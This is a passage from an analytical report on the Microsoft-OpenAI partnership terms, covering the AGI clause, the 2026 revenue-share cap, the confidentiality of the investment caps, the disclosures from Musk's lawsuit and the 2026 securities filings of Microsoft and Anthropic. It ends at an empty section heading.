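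The test made commercial sense for Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft's full return. But it reversed the original idea behind OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had said it would keep AGI out of its commercial deals, and now it could do so only after AGI had proved profitable enough to satisfy its investors.

More than a year after the 2023 agreement, the passage Fortune quoted from OpenAI's public description still left it to the board to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and it contained no profit test. The board could have concluded that OpenAI had built AGI as its charter defines it, and Microsoft could still have kept its rights to the system. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that is right, AGI already mattered much less as a limit on the license.

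### An expert panel from October 2025

As part of the recapitalization, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim before it affected Microsoft. They also reduced the effect that reaching AGI would have on their partnership.

| Microsoft's right | After the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends |
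| Exclusive license, and exclusive sale through Azure of the interface that developers use to access OpenAI's models | Exclusivity ends |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ends (or in 2030, if that comes first) |
| License to OpenAI's models and products | Continues through 2032 and includes AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |

Microsoft no longer risked losing the models its products depended on, so the revenue share was now the clearest financial consequence of AGI. Later reporting by The Information implies that, if OpenAI met its revenue targets, it would owe Microsoft about $97 billion on sales between some point in 2028 and the end of 2030. Spread over two and a half years, that is about $39 billion a year, so OpenAI would have saved more than $3 billion for each month sooner that the panel made its decision.

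The panel made it harder for OpenAI to act on this incentive but did not reduce the incentive. If OpenAI believed it had a one-in-five chance of persuading the panel, and success would end the payments a year sooner, declaring AGI would still be worth almost $8 billion on average. The October announcement described no penalty for a failed claim.

Microsoft would lose its revenue share if OpenAI declared AGI, but it could also benefit from a declaration. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the contract limited how much computing it could use for its models. Microsoft was probably not eager to lose tens of billions of dollars to escape that limit, especially since OpenAI said the thresholds were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

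A panel could have given the public a more trustworthy answer than either company. But *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (2025) raised the question of who would choose the experts. The companies' announcement did not explain this, what evidence the panel would see, or whether it would publish its reasons. Because OpenAI had to declare AGI first, the panel could reject a premature claim but had no announced power to examine a system that OpenAI preferred not to call AGI.

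The definition of AGI that the experts would have used is also uncertain. The recapitalization abolished investors' caps, so "the maximum total profits" that early investors could receive no longer had a limit. The companies must have dropped the 2023 profit test, replaced it with a fixed amount, or kept a formula that no longer made sense. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition "remains the same," but they didn't publish it.

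This secrecy mattered because OpenAI's mission is about AGI. If its directors believe they have built a system that can outperform people at most work, they have reason to be more careful about who can use it and how. Regulators and the public would also want to know. But when declaring AGI would save the company billions of dollars, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a declaration reflects a technical finding or a financial need. Silence would be similarly hard to interpret, since OpenAI might be unsure whether it had built AGI or might want to avoid a fight with Microsoft.

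### The end of the AGI condition

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," but would stop sooner if the payments reached a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share and would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though the license would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

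Willison and Foley both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead. Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (2026), reported that the panel was gone too and that OpenAI might never have to announce that it had reached AGI. The companies' announcement does not mention the panel or Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which the October agreement had also tied to AGI. But its wording leaves little doubt that the revenue share no longer depends on AGI.

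OpenAI may not have gained an earlier end date. Field describes the old payments as continuing in perpetuity unless OpenAI declared AGI, but The Information's *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share* (2025) reported that the original agreement gave Microsoft its 20 percent only through 2030. If that date was still in force, the amendment kept it and removed OpenAI's chance to stop paying sooner by reaching AGI.

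Under the new terms, revenue-share payments do not change if OpenAI declares a system to be AGI. That makes any future declaration more believable, but it also gives OpenAI less reason to make one. The announced terms also no longer include an outside body to examine the claim.

The 2019 plan to keep AGI out of commercial deals has also largely disappeared. Microsoft's license has included AGI since October 2025 and is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to other companies. Wider access could spread the benefits of AGI beyond one corporation, which fits OpenAI's mission better than an exclusive license. But no contract term now automatically keeps AGI from Microsoft, so the decision to withhold a system depends on OpenAI's directors and its safety commitments.

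### What a $38 billion cap covers

The companies did not publish the amount of the cap. Two weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* (2026) reported previously undisclosed terms of the amendment. MT Newswires' *OpenAI Poised for $97 Billion in Savings Through 2030* (2026) summarized the article, gave the cap as $38 billion, and attributed that figure to one unnamed person. Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, said it could not immediately verify the figure. OpenAI has confirmed that a cap exists, but the amount comes only from The Information's source. The figure has no apparent connection to the investors' caps of 2019, which also came to about $38 billion.

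At 20 percent, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion in sales. It then owes Microsoft nothing on further sales, even if this happens years before 2030. The Information calculated the saving by comparing the cap with the $135 billion that OpenAI might have paid through 2030 if it met its long-term revenue goals. That payment implies $675 billion in sales, more than 50 times OpenAI's approximate revenue for 2025.

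| OpenAI's total sales through 2030 | Payment at 20% without a cap | Payment with the cap | Saving | Average rate with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | None | 20% |
| $190 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion | None | 20% |
| $400 billion | $80 billion | $38 billion | $42 billion | 9.5% |
| $675 billion | $135 billion | $38 billion | $97 billion | 5.6% |

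OpenAI therefore saves the $97 billion only if it is very successful. If its sales are disappointing, the cap saves it little or nothing, and the company keeps paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue.

The estimate also leaves out the payments OpenAI will no longer receive from Microsoft. If those payments would have totaled $10 billion through 2030, OpenAI's net saving would be $87 billion even if it met its targets.

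OpenAI had already expected to pay less. In 2025 it told some shareholders that the share of revenue going to Microsoft and other commercial partners would fall from just under 20 percent to about 8 percent by the end of the decade, The Information reported. That would have let OpenAI keep more than $50 billion extra. The $97 billion comparison is based on the full 20 percent, so the two savings probably overlap, and adding them would exaggerate the change.

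Payments made before April 2026 may or may not count toward the cap. Neither OpenAI's announcement, which refers to "a total cap", nor the MT Newswires summary gives a starting date. If the estimated payments of about $3.4 billion for 2024 and 2025 count, OpenAI has at most $34.6 billion left to pay from the start of 2026, which corresponds to $173 billion in sales instead of $190 billion. Counting payments from before 2024 would slightly lower both the $34.6 billion and the $173 billion.

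Microsoft's reported income from OpenAI does not settle this, because the $24.1 billion that Prior cites in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026) combines the revenue share with other commercial arrangements. The starting date also matters less for a fast-growing company. According to MT Newswires, OpenAI would probably reach the cap in 2028 if it met its targets, and at that pace a $17 billion difference in sales would amount to a few months at most.

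The timing of the payments is also unclear. In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would make them "over a longer period of time." Delay can benefit OpenAI even if the total stays the same. If its money could earn 10 percent a year, paying Microsoft $5 billion in five years would be equivalent to paying $3.1 billion today. It is unclear from the April announcement whether this delay still applies, or whether OpenAI could finish paying after 2030 for sales it made earlier.

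### How the cap changes each company's incentives

Once OpenAI reaches the cap, the revenue share no longer makes its low-margin products hard to sell, but the cap can affect its decisions before then. If OpenAI is confident that it will reach the cap, extra sales change when it pays but not the total it owes. An additional $1 billion in sales in 2026 would raise that year's payment by $200 million and reduce the last payment, in 2028, by the same amount. At an interest rate of 10 percent, paying two years early costs OpenAI about $35 million, or 3.5 percent of the extra sales. If OpenAI expects to fall short of $190 billion in sales, the same $1 billion costs it the full 20 percent.

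OpenAI therefore has more reason to cut prices and pursue growth if it already expects to do well. This could help or harm safety. OpenAI will have more money for testing once the payments stop, but it will also earn more from each additional sale, so delaying a product will cost it more.

Until OpenAI reaches the cap, Microsoft receives 20 cents of every dollar of OpenAI's sales, even if OpenAI sells at a loss. Afterward, Microsoft's gains depend on the value of its shares and on its other business with OpenAI. Unprofitable growth would hurt Microsoft as a shareholder, although it could still profit by supplying the computing power.

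Microsoft appears to have given up a lot, about $97 billion. With roughly a quarter of OpenAI's shares, it would recover about $24 billion of that through its stake if every dollar OpenAI saved added a dollar to the company's value. In return, it no longer risked AGI ending the payments early. That alone would justify the cap only if Microsoft thought an early end was very likely. If the payments would either stop at $20 billion because of AGI or continue to $135 billion, a guaranteed $38 billion would be a fair exchange only if the chance of AGI stopping them was about 84 percent.

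Even the $38 billion is not guaranteed, because OpenAI will owe that much only if its sales are high enough. Microsoft probably doubted OpenAI's revenue targets or highly valued the other terms, which included the end of its own payments to OpenAI. It may also have wanted to depend less on the partnership. David Berry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft was "reducing its exposure to OpenAI" and working with Anthropic. Foley's colleague Wes Miller thought the looser agreement might also distract regulators worried that Microsoft was locking customers in.

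OpenAI had a more immediate use for the cap because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Standard reported that a limit on the payments could strengthen OpenAI's long-term case to investors. Investors could not have calculated the cap's value from the companies' announcements alone.

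## 2019 to 2026: Why the terms stayed private and how a lawsuit exposed them

OpenAI and Microsoft announced most stages of their partnership but left out most of the financial terms. When they reached a preliminary agreement on restructuring OpenAI in September 2025, they withheld the detailed financial terms, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO* (2025). Both companies responded to Fortune's request for details by referring to their joint statement. The figures needed to calculate the nonprofit's residual under the 2023 terms became public only in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, after the recapitalization had abolished those terms.

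### Reasons for keeping the terms private

Before the trial, Microsoft asked the court to redact information from the deposition of Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, on the grounds that it was competitively sensitive, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers postponed a decision because the parties were still negotiating how to treat such information at trial. Her order does not describe the information or the harm Microsoft expected. Any other reasons for keeping the terms private are inferences from how the contracts worked and how the companies behaved.

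A competitor that knew the revenue share could use it to undercut OpenAI on price. Suppose an OpenAI product costs 60 cents to provide. A competitor that can estimate this cost well and knows that Microsoft takes 20 percent of sales can work out that OpenAI must charge 75 cents to break even. If the competitor charges 70 cents for a similar product, OpenAI will lose 4 cents on every sale by matching the price. A return cap doesn't change the cost of a sale, so the risk of being undercut gives OpenAI much less reason to hide its caps.

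Secrecy about the caps could have helped OpenAI bargain with new investors. If someone offering $1 billion under a cap of six times the investment learned that Microsoft had received a cap of 20 times in 2019, they might have held out for 10 times. Investors could then have taken another $4 billion before the nonprofit received its residual, so the nonprofit had an interest in secrecy too. But those investors often knew more than the public did. The Information learned about the 2023 profit test for AGI from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. A careful investor would also have asked how much other holders would receive, because they couldn't value a capped claim without knowing that.

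Neither company needed a special reason to keep the terms private. US law does not generally require private companies to publish their contracts with investors. Listed companies such as Microsoft must disclose more, but only what matters to their own shareholders.

Both companies may also have wanted to avoid criticism. Microsoft's chief financial officer privately doubted in 2019 that the cap on its returns was very constraining, and Musk's lawyers wrote that OpenAI left the cap's size out of its announcement at Microsoft's request. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI’s $100 billion mega deal doesn’t make a lot of sense*, reported that Microsoft's leaders had worked to keep regulators from noticing their dealings with OpenAI.

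Embarrassment explains only some of this secrecy. OpenAI published its highest multiple, 100 times the investment, but withheld the later, lower ones, even though they would have shown that the multiples were falling as it had predicted. Embarrassment better explains its silence about the 20 percent annual increase and the $275 billion total, because both made it less likely that most of the money would reach the nonprofit.

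### Who could see the terms

Several groups could see parts of the contracts, but each had limited ability or reason to act as a check for the public.

| Group | What it could see | Limits as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's directors | Contracts that needed their approval | Relied on OpenAI's managers for information |
| Microsoft | Its own terms, and major decisions that needed its consent | Was the other party to the deal |
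| Other investors | Their own terms and the documents OpenAI gave them | Gained from higher caps |
| Employees | The agreement governing their own claims | Gained from higher caps |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Information they obtained while reviewing the restructuring | Published no valuation of the nonprofit's old claim |
| Internal Revenue Service | The nonprofit's annual return, which is public | The 2024 return did not record the claim at anything like its market value |
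| Competition authorities | Contracts and internal documents they requested | Studied competition and kept commercial details confidential |

When OpenAI signed its deals with Microsoft in 2019, 2021 and 2023, the nonprofit's directors were in the best position to protect its mission because they had a duty to uphold it and the authority to see the contracts.

But managers did not always keep the directors informed. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media, GeekWire reported. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed." Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. The episode makes the directors' formal right to information less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that they missed anything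 in Microsoft's $10 billion investment two months later.

Employees had less reason to object to generous terms. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

### What the competition authorities published

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC can demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the agency's staff published their findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They explained that public statements about the deals had left gaps in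 both the public's understanding and their own.

The staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies significant financial stakes and some revenue-sharing rights. The developers also had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. The staff noted that this could reduce an investor's potential losses. For example, a cloud company might invest $4 billion in a developer that spends $3 billion of it on the company's computing services. If the company keeps 30 percent of those sales as profit, it earns $900 million even if its stake becomes worthless.

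At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Some partnerships gave the cloud company access to confidential information about the developer's finances and customers. An investor with this information knows much more than the public about whether the developer can afford its commitments.

The staff combined some findings and removed the names from others to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Black bars in the published version cover the details of how partners share revenue, one company's internal comments about acquiring an AI developer, and the subject on which another company could advise its partner.

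The FTC had used its legal powers to obtain internal documents from both companies, but its study added nothing to what the public knew about Microsoft's return cap. The study described Microsoft's profit as "reportedly" capped at $92 billion, citing OpenAI's website and Fortune's 2023 article. It also noted that, to the FTC's knowledge, the nature of Microsoft's ownership in OpenAI had not been publicly disclosed.

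The staff were studying competition and recommended watching whether the partnerships limited other companies' access to computing and engineers, made it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, or gave the cloud companies an unfair information advantage. They did not examine whether OpenAI's nonprofit had received a fair price.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation. The authority found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to outright control. It was examining who could direct OpenAI's policy, so it did not have to decide whether Microsoft's financial terms were fair to the nonprofit.

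### How the lawsuit opened the record

Musk sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by misusing money he had given for a particular charitable purpose, and Microsoft of helping them. Musk had donated about $38 million in OpenAI's early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The court narrowed the case before trial. It ruled that Musk could not seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a filing. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the claim against Microsoft to a jury because Musk had identified "considerable evidence" that the company knew of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She rejected a separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense.

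Many of the companies' internal documents became public that month. GeekWire examined more than 200, including emails, memos and deposition transcripts. Musk's lawyers had selected them to support his case, so they are only a partial record. Redactions also hid some details, such as the cost of the computing OpenAI wanted in 2017 and the names of people Altman and Microsoft had discussed as possible OpenAI directors.

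Gonzalez Rogers then set rules that made further disclosure likely. Her *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. She also told the parties to negotiate over sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents, so Microsoft might still keep some of them private.

On May 7, 2026, David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, told the jury that under the 2023 terms OpenAI would have needed to pay holders $275 billion before the nonprofit received its residual. Four days later, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Satya Nadella about a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent the company's board in January 2023. The memo contained the $92 billion figure, and a footnote described the 20 percent annual increase. Nadella confirmed the figures, GeekWire reported.

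Journalists had published both of Microsoft's terms in 2023, so the memo mainly turned leaks into confirmed facts. The $275 billion total was new.

In the last days of testimony, Microsoft executive Michael Wetter said the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including its investment, infrastructure and hosting costs, would pass $100 billion by June 2026. He put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. GeekWire compared this with a report in The Information that Microsoft's OpenAI-related revenue had exceeded $30 billion from 2023 to 2025. The larger figure runs to the end of 2025 and includes Azure server rentals and sales of Microsoft's Copilot products. Even after the trial, public figures for Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI varied widely.

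Other terms remained private. About $175 billion of the $275 billion belonged to holders other than Microsoft, the nonprofit and the University of Michigan, and the public still has no breakdown of their claims.

### The nonprofit's staff and Microsoft's say over its board

Under questioning from Molo, Nadella also acknowledged that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. His answer is weak evidence about the grants, because the nonprofit gave about $41 million in 2025. But Luciano-Adams also reported that it had no full-time employees until recently. Without its own staff to analyze a deal with Microsoft, the nonprofit would have had to hire outside advisers or rely on the for-profit's managers, who needed Microsoft's money to run the business.

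Microsoft also influenced who sat on the nonprofit's board. After the directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary and offered to hire him and any employees who followed. It estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors. The offer made the employees' threats to leave more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

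On November 21, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft executives in a text thread. The names became public when Nadella testified. Nadella had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined the board. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later became a director.

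Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith considered former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers "too risky," but Summers joined the board and stayed until November 2025. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones.

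Microsoft had no formal veto, but its opinion mattered. When Altman proposed a board that included Summers, he asked the executives, "can you guys live with it?" according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*.

Microsoft had a conflict of interest, because the new directors would oversee OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. A charity may have good reasons to avoid directors with ties to a competitor, but a director who knew Google's or Amazon's cloud business could have helped the nonprofit judge whether Microsoft was offering it a good deal. Molo asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

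### What outsiders could not judge

OpenAI said in 2019 that it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone. Checking that promise in dollar terms required knowing the total of all caps and the rule for increasing them. The public did not have this information, so during the 2025 dispute over the recapitalization it could not reliably estimate what the nonprofit was giving up.

Outsiders also could not tell whether the nonprofit's representatives had bargained well. In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can." The email looks bad coming from someone negotiating for a charity's subsidiary. Still, the deal they signed the next month capped Microsoft's return at six times its investment, much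 lower than the 2019 cap of 20 times. Altman may have been flattering an investor while getting better terms for OpenAI. The public did not learn of the investment until 2023 or see the email until 2026.

GeekWire also found the valuations behind the recapitalization in the court filings. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, had estimated OpenAI's value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, had put it at $353 billion. The companies completed the deal at an implied value of $500 billion.

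The nonprofit's position under the old terms depended heavily on which figure was right. The table assumes that OpenAI pays out its entire value after one annual increase in the caps, when they total $330 billion, and excludes investors who joined after 2023.

| Estimate of OpenAI's value | Nonprofit under the old terms | Share of OpenAI's value |
|---|---|---|
| $177 billion (top of Morgan Stanley's range) | At most $7 billion | At most 4% |
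| $353 billion (Goldman Sachs) | $30 billion | 9% |
| $500 billion (value at closing) | $177 billion | 35% |

The Foundation's 26 percent stake looks generous on either bank's estimate, and on Goldman's it is worth three times as much as the old claim. At $500 billion, the stake looks too small before counting the warrant. The table also leaves out the old claim's larger share of any growth above the caps.

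Microsoft's position changed in the opposite direction. Its capped claim, $110 billion after one increase, would have been 31 percent of Goldman's valuation but only 22 percent of $500 billion. The companies' September 2025 memorandum gave Microsoft 32.5 percent, before new investors diluted its stake to about 27 percent. The 32.5 percent stake is close to the 31 percent that Goldman's valuation would imply, although nobody has shown that the companies calculated it this way.

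The public saw the banks' estimates in January 2026, about three months after the deal closed. Publishing them earlier might have helped OpenAI by giving people a reason to think the nonprofit's 26 percent share was fair. It would also have let critics ask why the nonprofit should accept a share based on an old valuation when investors were paying a much higher price.

The companies also did not publish the 2023 profit test for AGI. Outsiders could not see how much money depended on the board's decision about AGI, or that Microsoft had helped screen the people who might make it.

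Altman testified at the trial that Microsoft could commercialize AGI only to the extent that OpenAI did so itself or with other partners, so if OpenAI held back a system for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get it either. That would remove one danger, but OpenAI would still give up its own income from any system it withheld. People outside the company did not hear this explanation until May 2026.

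### Whether private oversight was enough

The best defense of confidentiality is that the people responsible for protecting the mission could see the terms, and that a charity should not publish them just to satisfy public curiosity when doing so would weaken its bargaining position and make it more expensive to raise money.

The trial evidence gives reasons to doubt the first part of this defense. The directors could see the contract, but they apparently had little or no staff of their own, and managers did not always tell them about important decisions. In 2023 they showed they could act against management by dismissing Altman, but Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees helped force them to reverse the decision, and most of them left the board. Their access to the contract was less useful because Microsoft could threaten to take over the company's staff.

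The attorneys general were more independent of Microsoft, but their reviews concerned the restructuring, and OpenAI had already accepted three rounds of investment from Microsoft by the time they finished in 2025. They demanded changes to the new structure but could not renegotiate the multiples OpenAI had granted years earlier. They also did not publish enough for anyone else to check their conclusion about the price.

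Before the trial, OpenAI wanted to rely on the attorneys general's decision not to object. Gonzalez Rogers let its witnesses mention the negotiations but not the decision or any details. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned the officials, and the jury would have heard what she called a "one-sided presentation." She did not rule on the quality of the reviews. People outside the courtroom also know the outcome but very little of the reasoning behind it.

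The argument about the cost of raising money is harder to test. Fortune published Microsoft's $92 billion cap 12 days before the investment became official in January 2023, and the deal went ahead. Other outlets reported the annual increase later that year, and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024. The leaks did not stop investors, but they may have affected the terms. If publicity had pushed the cap on Microsoft's $10 billion from six times the investment to seven, Microsoft could have taken another $10 billion before the nonprofit received its residual.

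OpenAI could have avoided most of this problem by publishing the sum of all caps, the rule for annual increases and the order of payment. The public could then have estimated the residual without learning what any one investor had negotiated. A competitor could not have used these figures to undercut OpenAI's prices. New investors might have used them in bargaining, but they probably had much of the information already. Confidentiality was a reasonable way to protect individual contracts, but it is much harder to justify for the total that investors had to receive before a charity got its share of the profits.

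### A verdict about timing

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on OpenAI being liable. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that the jury had answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on the allegations. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

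The verdict therefore left the main dispute about the terms unresolved. Schizer had testified that the nonprofit's share under the 2023 agreement raised questions about fairness. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, challenged this view, saying some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, Local News Matters reported. Coates told the jury that the nonprofit had turned $60 million into $200 billion, a very rare rate of growth.

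His $200 billion figure does not address Schizer's criticism of the 2023 terms, because it comes mainly from the shares that the nonprofit received when OpenAI abolished those terms in 2025. It also does not show whether the nonprofit could have negotiated a larger stake. Another of OpenAI's experts, the law professor Daniel Hemel, found that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. This suggests that OpenAI's basic structure is normal, but it has little bearing on how much a charity should let investors take.

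The verdict also showed that donors who want to challenge such terms may run out of time to sue if they wait to learn the prices. Questioned by Microsoft's lawyer, Nadella said Musk had not contacted him to object in 2019, when the partnership began, in 2020, when Microsoft received an exclusive license to the GPT-3 model, or in 2023, when it invested $10 billion. Musk had complained publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." The general direction of the partnership was public in those years, but most of the prices were not.

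The public also learned more because Gonzalez Rogers had the jury consider the time limits together with the rest of the case. If she had held a separate trial on the time limits first and the jury had reached the same verdict, Nadella might never have had to answer questions about the memo.

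## 2026: What stock-market filings disclose about Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Musk's lawsuit exposed the terms that his lawyers needed for their case. Securities filings are a more regular source, because a company that sells shares to the public must publish its accounts and some of its contracts. Microsoft has done this for decades, and Anthropic started in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing. OpenAI had made no public filing of its own by mid-November.

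### What a listed company must publish

US securities law is built around materiality. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. The main rules that bear on AI partnerships are these:

| Subject | What the company must publish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Material contracts outside its ordinary business, and ordinary ones on which the business substantially depends | The company may redact some terms |
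| Related parties | Deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive or holder of more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares has a material interest | Holders of non-voting shares fall outside the 5 percent test |
| Large customers | Revenue from each customer that provides at least 10 percent of the total | The company need not name the customer |
| Risk factors | The main reasons an investment could go badly | The company chooses the wording |

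Under accounting rules, a company that owns enough of another business to influence it must also report its material dealings with that business.

Companies can black out parts of the contracts they file. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the test in Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company may omit a term if it treats the term as private or confidential and the term is not material. It can therefore hide the price of a chip if investors can value the business without it, but it must publish a term that would change their view of the business, even if competitors want to see it.

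The company applies this test itself, without advance permission, although the SEC's staff can ask for the full text and object. The SEC does not judge whether the terms are fair. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved the shares or judged the document's accuracy.

### Microsoft's single figure for OpenAI

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 70 percent of its AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. These figures imply total AI sales of about $34 billion.

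OpenAI was probably too small to count as a large customer under the 10 percent rule. Microsoft's sales were $90 billion in the last quarter of that year alone, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Microsoft more likely had to publish the figure because it owns about 27 percent of OpenAI. If it had sold the same computing to a company it had no stake in, it might never have published the figure.

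The $24.1 billion combines OpenAI's cloud purchases with its revenue share, the reported 20 percent of sales that it pays Microsoft. Microsoft has to build and run data centers to earn the cloud income, but collecting the revenue share costs it almost nothing. The split between the two could vary widely, depending on OpenAI's sales over the same twelve months.

| OpenAI's sales in the year, if | Revenue share at 20% | Cloud and other revenue | Microsoft's profit, if it keeps 30% of cloud and other revenue |
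|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $3 billion | $21.1 billion | $9.3 billion |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $20.1 billion | $10.0 billion |
| $30 billion | $6 billion | $18.1 billion | $11.4 billion |

The table assumes that Microsoft books the whole revenue share in the year of the sales. Even so, Microsoft's profit from OpenAI varies by more than $2 billion while the published total stays the same.

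OpenAI's revenue-share payments stop once they reach a fixed total, but its cloud purchases can keep growing. Without separate figures for the two, outsiders cannot tell how much of that total OpenAI has paid or how much income Microsoft will lose when the payments end.

Newsquawk also raises the concern that Microsoft partly finances its own customer, an example of what the FTC's staff called circular spending. Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of its promised $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of a Microsoft quarterly report. Even if OpenAI had saved all of that money and spent it on Azure in the year to June 2026, more than half of the $24.1 billion would have come from elsewhere. Some came from OpenAI's customers and some from its other investors, who have been covering its losses.

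Microsoft also reports gains on its stakes, separately from sales. In the quarter to June 2026, according to Constellation Research, it recorded paper gains of $3.4 billion on OpenAI and almost as much, $3.2 billion, on OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic.

### Anthropic's sales through its partners' clouds

Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where cloud customers can buy other companies' software. These marketplaces generated 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The 2026 share was about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion in total revenue.

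The cloud companies keep part of what the customer pays. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the prospectus was public, explained that Anthropic books these sales gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense.

Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20. Under gross accounting, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and $20 in expenses. Under net accounting, it would report $80 in revenue and no expense. Anthropic ends up with $80 either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under gross accounting.

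If the cloud providers kept 20 percent of all marketplace sales, they would have received about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue would then have been $16.3 billion gross and $14.7 billion net. Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's requires knowing whether OpenAI reports sales through Microsoft and Amazon gross or net. Otherwise one company may appear to be ahead, or growing faster, because of how it accounts for commissions. This problem gets worse as marketplaces make up a larger share of sales.

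Gross accounting can also obscure how much Amazon and Google received in commissions. A sales and marketing total may combine these payments with advertising and salaries, so readers need a separate figure for the commissions.

Anthropic pays a marketplace commission only on sales that the cloud company makes, whereas Microsoft receives a share of what OpenAI sells directly to its own customers. On sales of $16.3 billion, a 20 percent share of all of them would cost $3.3 billion, about twice as much as a 20 percent commission on the marketplace sales alone. Anthropic can also reduce the commission by selling more of its products itself.

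### What Anthropic owes for computing

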